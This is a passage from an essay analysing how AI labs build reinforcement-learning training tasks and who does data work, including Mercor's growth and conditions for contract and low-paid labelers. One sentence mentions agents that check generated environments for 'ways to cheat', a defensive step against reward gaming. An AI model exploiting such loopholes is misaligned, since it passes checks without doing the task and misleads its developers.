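Barnett and colleagues measured the requirement for training tasks by how long people would take to do them. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 math problems, which would take a person roughly six years of continuous work at five minutes each. Its RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. An RL stage with 1,000 times as much compute, comparable to the largest pretraining runs, would need about 6,000 years of work if the tasks grew in proportion. They estimated the likely order of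 magnitude at 10,000 years, similar to the total human effort behind the video game GTA V.

Whether people could build that much depends on the length of the tasks. Ten thousand years is 120,000 month-long tasks, which would cost $240 million at $2,000 each. A frontier lab could afford this, since Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. But $2,000 is probably far too little for a task that takes a person a month. At a week of engineering per task, the work would also require about 2,400 engineers working for a year, and Mechanize has about 35 people. If the tasks were a day long, the lab would need 3.65 million of them, which would cost $7.3 billion at the same price per task.

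Barnett and colleagues proposed "replication training" as a solution. A model gets a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write software that behaves identically. Its output can be checked against the original program, and the internet has plenty of programs to copy. They suggested starting with small command-line tools, such as obscure encryption programs, and moving on to websites, professional software and games. They admitted that good tests would still take substantial engineering, that programmers seldom need exact copies, and that the method wouldn't teach management or planning outside software.

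This is hard to reconcile with the August essay, which predicted that labs would move away from procedurally generated tasks and toward full-time experts who craft each task individually. The essay also predicted a fivefold rise in spending per task, but spending per task should fall if an engineer's work on a testing system yields hundreds of tasks. One could argue that replication tasks are different because real software gives them a richness that generated puzzles lack, but that wouldn't explain the conflict over spending.

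Something close to replication training was in use by October 2026. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes agents that choose a function in an existing code repository, write a specification from its observable behavior and build an environment around it. For longer tasks, agents also broaden the requirements, make components depend on one another and write tests for the result. So agents now do much of the test writing that Barnett and colleagues thought would need engineers.

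### How developers generate tasks

The simplest method turns pull requests from open-source projects into tasks. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and it often comes with a description of the problem, which becomes the prompt, and tests for the solution, which become the grader. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an agent that installed the necessary software and kept an environment only if the pull request's fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none of the others. This produced 24,667 coding tasks.

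Developers can also plant new bugs in working code, so they don't have to depend on the supply of suitable pull requests. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes about 800,000 checkable tasks in at least nine programming languages, which Alibaba's researchers produced by extending earlier collections of this sort.

For tasks outside programming, DeepSeek had an agent create the whole environment. Given a category such as travel planning, the agent gathered data from the internet, stored it in a database and wrote tools for looking things up. It then wrote a simple task, a program to solve it and a program to check the answer. The solving program could use only the tools, so a model with the same tools could in principle solve the task. The agent corrected the programs until the checking program accepted the solving program's answer, then made the task harder and repeated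 the process.

One finished task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction, with a meal budget that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding such a plan means searching through many combinations, but checking a plan takes only a few comparisons, so a model can write tasks that it can't reliably solve. In a sample of 50, an experimental version of DeepSeek's model succeeded on the first attempt 12 percent of the time, and GPT-5 62 percent.

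DeepSeek discarded tasks that its model never solved in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. RL on these tasks alone substantially improved the model on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments it had not seen in training, while RL on coding and search tasks did not. DeepSeek's report lists about 85,000 agent tasks in total, with prompts that DeepSeek took from the internet or generated. Such cheap tasks could evidently improve a model a great deal in 2025. The finished model scored 73.1 percent on SWE-bench Verified, close to GPT-5's 74.9, although DeepSeek conceded that it still trailed the best closed models on complex tasks.

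### Comparisons with expert work

Mechanize cares most about whether a generated task trains a model as well as an expert-built one. The published evidence allows only rough comparisons. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) reports on a customer-support environment from the data company Surge, with tasks that domain experts designed. Training on it raised a model's score by 11.39 points on new tasks from the same environment and by 7.4 points on the retail part of τ²-Bench, an outside customer-service benchmark.

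*Agent World Model* (2026) instead describes 1,000 fully generated environments and argues that human-made ones are hard to scale, noting that two existing collections contain only three and five. *Rufus-Air* (2026) builds on this work with improved tasks and graders. RL on about 2,000 generated tasks raised its score on the same retail benchmark by 9.8 points. The two gains can't be ranked because the models, starting scores and training methods differed, but they give no sign of a large advantage for expert tasks on this benchmark. The Surge report leaves a direct comparison with synthetic tasks to future work.

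More careful comparisons of planted bugs suggest that how a bug arises matters more than whether a person made it. *SWE-smith* (2025) trained copies of a model on different kinds of bugs, using 507 successful repairs for each kind. Bugs from rule-based edits and bugs that appeared when a model rewrote a function from its description both worked about as well as bugs recreated from real pull requests. Bugs that a model planted on request were much less useful. In *BugPilot* (2025), agents introduced bugs by accident while trying to add features. Training on these bugs gave results 2 percent better than training on twice as many deliberate ones.

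*SWE-Lego* (2026) adds that generated tasks are more focused than real ones, touch fewer files and produce more usable solutions, and that training on a mixture works better than training on real tasks alone. But all three studies trained models to imitate successful attempts instead of using RL. Their real tasks came from the ordinary history of open-source projects, so none of them tested tasks that an engineer had spent a week making difficult and fair.

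### Cheap tasks and their faults

Generating tasks automatically can be very cheap. *Terminal-World* (2026) reports 5,723 working environments in which a model operates a computer through typed commands. Writing the tasks and building the environments cost $578 in model fees, or about ten cents per environment. The bottom of Barber and Denain's range is 2,000 times higher.

A task can run and still not be one that a lab would accept. In *AutoDataBench*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents the job of a data team. Each agent received an existing task and records of a particular model's attempts at it, and had 45 minutes to write a new task that exposed the same weaknesses. The new task counted as usable if it had no serious defect, such as a leaked answer, and the model solved it between one and four times in six attempts. The agents aimed at the right weaknesses but misjudged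 the difficulty of 75 to 85 percent of their tasks. No agent scored above 0.2 out of 1.

Extending the time to three hours raised the score of the best agent, Kimi K3, from 0.184 to 0.541, mainly because the agent could try drafts on the model and adjust them. A usable task cost $12.62 in fees for the writing agent, up from $11.88. That excludes the trial runs and final checks, but even ten times as much would be less than $200. The benchmark is also stricter than some labs, which would accept a task that a model solves 3 percent of the time. Such a model has an 83 percent chance of failing all six attempts, so the benchmark would usually reject the task. However, the agents started from good existing tasks, and Luo and colleagues didn't train a model on the new ones.

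Some faults in a collection of tasks can't be found by checking the tasks one at a time. The developers of K2-Horizon, a family of open models, varied their tasks carefully but always put the code in a folder called "workspace". *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the model kept looking for this folder in evaluations that stored the code elsewhere. When the prompt didn't name the right folder, the model needed twice as many commands, and the pass rate fell by 40 percent.

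Developers increasingly use agents for quality control as well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that open-source terminal tasks weren't good enough for Beam. Beam's developers put their own tasks through more than 15 checks by an AI judge and attached up to 460 labels to each, partly to find near-duplicates. *Tmax* (2026) describes a pipeline that drops tasks it can't repair, and cites earlier work in which repairing and filtering existing tasks improved RL results. These findings support Mechanize's view that quality matters, but also show that improving it can be partly automated.

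People still contribute, but often at a different stage. For *Fara-1.5* (2026), coding agents built copies of six kinds of application, such as email and calendars. The first versions usually had missing cases and buttons that did nothing, which people found over several rounds of review. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes environments that agents build from difficult coding sessions recorded by employees and outside partners. Other agents attempt the tasks, and a separate one looks for errors and ways to cheat. The experts contribute their knowledge through records of their ordinary work, so nobody has to write tasks.

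Mechanize's own work is less manual than the word "hand-crafted" in its August essay suggests. Its engineers spend most of their time directing coding agents because, in the company's words, "humans writing code is too slow". Mechanize already automates part of task creation and expects to automate more. Its engineers still choose which weakness to target and judge whether a failure is fair themselves. In DeepSeek's pipeline, agents do much of that judging as well.

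### Whether better environments would bring a jump

Greenblatt doubts that better environments will make progress jump. Some people argued in 2025 that it would, because labs had scaled up RL with poor environments and had yet to obtain good ones. He responds that labs had been improving their environments all along. He thinks these improvements drove a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so the existing trend already includes them. In his view, steady progress is the sum of many advances that each look like a breakthrough to the people working on them.

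He applies the same reasoning to agents that build environments. He expects them to help people build mediocre environments before they can build excellent ones alone, so the benefit should arrive gradually. In 2025 he guessed that agents might be about three years away from building high-quality environments mostly on their own. The pipelines of 2026 are consistent with gradual progress, but agents took over much of the construction sooner than his guess might suggest.

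Greenblatt does expect better environments to drive a substantial part of progress. He objects only to predictions of a sudden jump, and his objection is persuasive as a default. But people can call almost any advance part of the trend afterwards, even when the trend itself changes, as METR's measurements suggest it did among models released in 2025. A lab could test the idea by training the same model on an older and a newer set of environments, with the same amount of compute for each, but no lab has published such a comparison.

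## Who does the data work now

"Sweatshop data is over" could mean that frontier labs now spend their money on expert work, that full-time staff have replaced contractors, or that low-paid data work has ended. By late 2026, some of these claims had held up much better than others.

### Spending on experts and environments

In September 2025, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending $1 billion or more on environments. This is the best-known spending figure, but it describes a plan. Barber and Denain compare it with a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Anthropic is smaller than OpenAI, but even if it carried out its plan in full, it would probably spend far more on computing than on environments.

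A vendor's actual revenue is better evidence. Mercor, a San Francisco company, started in 2023 as a recruiting service that matched overseas engineers with technology firms. AI developers kept asking it for professionals who could produce training data, so it switched to that business. Its customers now include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Information reported on Mercor's accounts in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, which 茄子 (2026) summarizes in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor's revenue from January to June 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent of that, or roughly $560 million, came from companies that develop AI models.

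Press reports more often give a figure of $2 billion, which is an annualized rate, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Mercor reached that rate in June, when it earned about $167 million, and would have to keep up the same pace for a year to earn $2 billion. It told investors it expected an annualized rate of $2.8 billion by the end of 2026. The growth is still remarkable, especially since Mercor had lost a major customer. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had lost its work with Meta because of a security breach.

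Mercor is also moving into environments. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a New York startup that had spent two years building copies of hundreds of workplace applications in which AI agents can practice. In *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, Riley (2026) quotes Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, as writing that "the constraint has shifted to the environments themselves". Mechanize had made nearly the same claim a year earlier. Foody also had an interest in the claim, since his company was buying Deeptune and he had personally invested in it four months before.

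In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation of October 2025. A valuation mostly reflects what investors expect a company to earn later, so it is a weaker measure of the labs' present spending than Mercor's revenue. Part of the $750 million went to employees who sold their shares. Mercor hasn't said how much, according to Riley (2026) in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*.

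Other vendors, including Surge, Handshake and Turing, used to sell mainly human-labeled data but had added environments by January 2026. Barber and Denain's interviewees often said contracts for environments and tasks were worth six or seven figures per quarter. Forecasts for the whole industry are less useful. The consultancy Grand View Research valued data labeling at $3.8 billion in 2024 and expected it to exceed $17 billion within five years, but its total doesn't separate expert work, such as writing a legal rubric, from simple labeling, such as drawing a box around a pedestrian.

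The labs are spending heavily on expert work, but they may have added it on top of cheap labeling rather than shifted money away from that labeling. No lab publishes the split. One lab, Elon Musk's xAI, did visibly switch. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off at least 500 people from its data annotation team and was cutting generalist roles while adding specialists.

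### Contractors and full-time staff

Mechanize has about 35 people. Around 30,000 contractors work for Mercor, which pays them more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $930 a week each. At $45 an hour, the starting rate in an advertisement that led one copywriter to Mercor, this would be about 21 hours of work a week. This fits Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026), which describes tens of thousands of experts on part-time contracts.

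Contractors receive about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue, which would be roughly $410 million for the first half of 2026. A large part of what labs spend on expert data therefore goes to the kind of worker that Besiroglu and colleagues thought unsuitable. Mercor also advertises a network of more than five million experts (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*), but the 30,000 who work for it in a given week would be only 0.6 percent of that network.

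Comparing Mechanize with Mercor exaggerates the imbalance, because labs also employ their own staff for this work. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing". A lab that builds its own environments avoids paying a vendor's profit margin and keeps its training priorities secret. In some fields, such as AI research, its employees are also the experts. No lab says how many people it employs this way, so full-time staff may matter more than the public figures suggest.

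The Deeptune purchase suggests that the two groups do different work. Deeptune's team builds the simulated software, and the experts in Mercor's network write the tasks and graders. The essay's case for full-time work therefore seems stronger for the people who build environments than for the professionals who supply the tasks.

Mercor expects to pay contractors a smaller share of its revenue. Its gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27 percent in 2025 and 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026. It forecasts 56 percent by 2030, which would leave at most 44 percent of revenue for contractors. Forecasts for investors tend to be optimistic, though. Total pay to contractors could also still rise if revenue grew fast enough.

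Besiroglu and colleagues wrote that "future progress will depend on full-time specialists". Over the next sixteen months, models improved a great deal while labs bought more and more expert work from contractors. The claim could still be true if nearly all the useful data came from the labs' own employees, and no public evidence rules that out. But labs that routinely test whether data helps would have little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on contractors' work that didn't help.

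### How expert projects run

Reporting on the industry supports the essay's complaint that contractors work sporadically and without enough context. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for a March 2026 article in The Verge and New York Magazine (the Chinese news site ifeng carries a translation). Most asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

One of them, Katya, had worked in content marketing until AI automated much of it. Mercor put her on a project where several hundred people wrote questions for a chatbot, along with ideal answers and detailed rubrics. Each task took hours, and she enjoyed the work and thought the pay was good. The project paused two days after she joined, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been counting on the money for an apartment deposit. A later project was almost the same, but she also had to find questions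 the model couldn't answer, in the same amount of time and for $8 less per hour.

Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed about Mercor described projects in which demands grew, time limits shortened and pay fell. New recruits replaced workers who couldn't keep up. Chris, who had written for television, had to use a program that tracked his hours to the second and monitored everything he did on his computer. He was afraid of looking slow, so he read the instructions with the tracker off. If he ran over the time limit, he switched it off again and finished the work unpaid. The data companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and to catch people who use AI.

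Hourly rates can nevertheless be high. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) mentions rates of $150 and more, but describes even the most qualified workers as expendable. A year's income is hard to infer from an hourly rate when projects last a few days and the gaps between them last months. Dzieza's interviewees volunteered to talk, and people with complaints may be more likely to volunteer, so the article can't establish how common these experiences are. But the accounts are closely consistent, and several came from people who had liked their first projects.

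These conditions affect the data too. A retail specialist had to invent tasks that a model would fail, and her time limit per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She began asking chatbots how to change her prompts to make a model fail, then asking another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-written. The customer was paying for human expertise but got work that chatbots had helped write. Barber and Denain heard of the same problem from the buyers' side. One founder told them that finding experts "isn't that hard", but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher at a newer lab asked how anyone could be sure that contractors weren't simply using language models.

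This is probably the best evidence for Mechanize's preference for permanent staff, who have less reason to hide how long a task took. But steadier projects, realistic time limits and pay for reading instructions would remove much of the pressure to do so without making anyone permanent. Contractors can also work with plenty of context. In what Mercor calls world-building, teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers play the staff of an imaginary company, such as a mining firm considering entering the data center business. They get email accounts and calendars and produce a hundred or more documents, which another team uses to write tasks. One worker remembered several 16-hour days in a row.

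### Low-paid work

Nineteen days after the essay appeared, Perrigo (2025) replied in TIME with *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?*. He had earlier reported that Meta used an outsourcing company's workers in Kenya, some of whom earned as little as $1.50 an hour, to remove harmful posts, and that OpenAI used workers from the same company to make ChatGPT less toxic. Perrigo agreed that "the big money has indeed moved toward expert data", but denied that the low-paid work had disappeared, pointing to the thousands of contractors who still moderate content for Meta and TikTok.

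Moderation is a rather weak counterexample, since it mainly serves to clean up a platform, even if a company later uses the moderators' decisions as training data. Perrigo has more relevant evidence from Milagros Miceli, who studies data workers at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. She told him that her group didn't see the traditional workforce shrinking, and added, "Quite the opposite." Many of these workers now check whether existing AI models behave as intended. Miceli said they were the same people who had previously moderated content and labeled data.

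Miceli was describing what researchers observe and gave no count, so her remark can't show how fast the workforce is growing. But she does identify something outsiders can easily miss, which is that when one kind of task disappears, the people who did it can move to another badly paid one. Dzieza expects something similar for experts. In an extract on Longreads, he writes that the number of data workers may keep rising, although each gig will last only until machines can imitate it.

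Three months after Perrigo's reply, AFP's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) described the older kind of labeling in Kenya and Colombia. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of an 800-member data labelers' association in Nairobi, spoke of spending whole days outlining wounds in crime-scene photographs to train an AI system to write autopsy reports. Oskarina Fuentes works from her home in Medellín for five platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task.

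AFP also reports that Scale AI has hired at both ends of the market. Its subsidiary Outlier offered $30 to $50 an hour to experts in subjects such as biology. Another subsidiary, Remotasks, paid about one cent for tasks that can take hours, which Kanyugi compared to "modern slavery". Scale AI says that its hourly rates equal or exceed the local minimum wage. The reported one-cent pay and the company's claim could both be true if Scale AI calculates its rates from the time it expects a task to take and the worker needs much longer, but AFP doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

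Unpaid time lowers these wages further. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South who spent an average of 22.7 hours a week on their platform. They received no pay for 7.8 of those hours, about a third. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who interviewed online data workers from 30 countries, says the platforms have long expected people to train themselves in their own time and at their own expense.

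The best evidence of very cheap work in 2026 comes from China, where subcontractors passed down the order described earlier until it paid 1.5 to 3 yuan per item (roughly 20 to 40 US cents). Workers' hourly earnings can't be calculated from that price alone, but it does show that buyers of data for language models could still end up with mass-produced material, whether or not they wanted it, more than a year after Mechanize declared it over.

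Low-paid data work also exists in rich countries. The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 in depth for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mostly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Only 23 percent had health insurance through their employer.

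About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Only 30 percent said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight without pay makes about $11.80 an hour overall. The survey is small, and both organizations campaign for better conditions, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The respondents also earned much more than the "few dollars per hour" in the essay's description of sweatshop data. Still, the survey contradicts the idea of a choice between cheap labor abroad and well-paid expertise at home.

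Some of the work in the survey was not simple, such as rating the quality of search results for Google. 87 percent of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training, and more than half of those with a time limit found it too short to do the task accurately. Dzieza's experts earned three times the wage and complained of much the same thing.

The xAI layoffs are the clearest sign of falling demand for generalists. They show that a lab can suddenly decide it needs fewer of them, but not that the demand vanished, because other companies may have hired the same people. Nobody has published a worldwide count of data workers that would show whether low-paid work grew or shrank between 2025 and 2026, but reports from several countries are enough to reject the claim that it ended.

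### What the essay's wording supports

Mechanize's best reply is that the essay is about what makes the best models better, not about total employment. Workers who outline wounds in photographs for a few cents are irrelevant to that question, however many there are. So are people who check that a finished model still behaves properly, since their work may keep a product reliable without improving the best models.

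Most of the text supports this reading. Besiroglu and colleagues twice introduce their proposals with "to move beyond current AI capabilities", and they list things that "will need to change", which implies that the change had not happened yet. They do write that data generation should stop being "a low-status activity outsourced to workers in poor countries", but there they are describing how the industry ought to think of the work, and they don't claim that those workers had lost their jobs. TIME's summary of the essay, that low-paid digital labor is becoming a thing of the past, fits the title much better than the argument.

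Even so, Mechanize chose the title, and it states without qualification that sweatshop data is over. Readers who saw only those four words could reasonably conclude that the people who did the work had moved on to something better. The narrower reading also can't justify the claim about full-time staff, because the essay expressly rules out high-skill contractors as a way to teach models the new abilities.

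Even if the title's claim covers only frontier models, it needs evidence that simple human judgments no longer help them. Some of the work that Mercor sells to AI developers looks much like the older kind. In her second project, Katya graded conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be practicing their English in Malaysia and Vietnam. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026), a post of 30 November 2026, quotes an email recruiting for Mercor's network of "generalist" experts, who write prompts and reference answers and grade model output for the research teams behind leading AI models. The labs are apparently still willing to pay for these generalists' ratings, though the generalists may earn far more than sweatshop wages and their ratings may add little to what the newest models can do.
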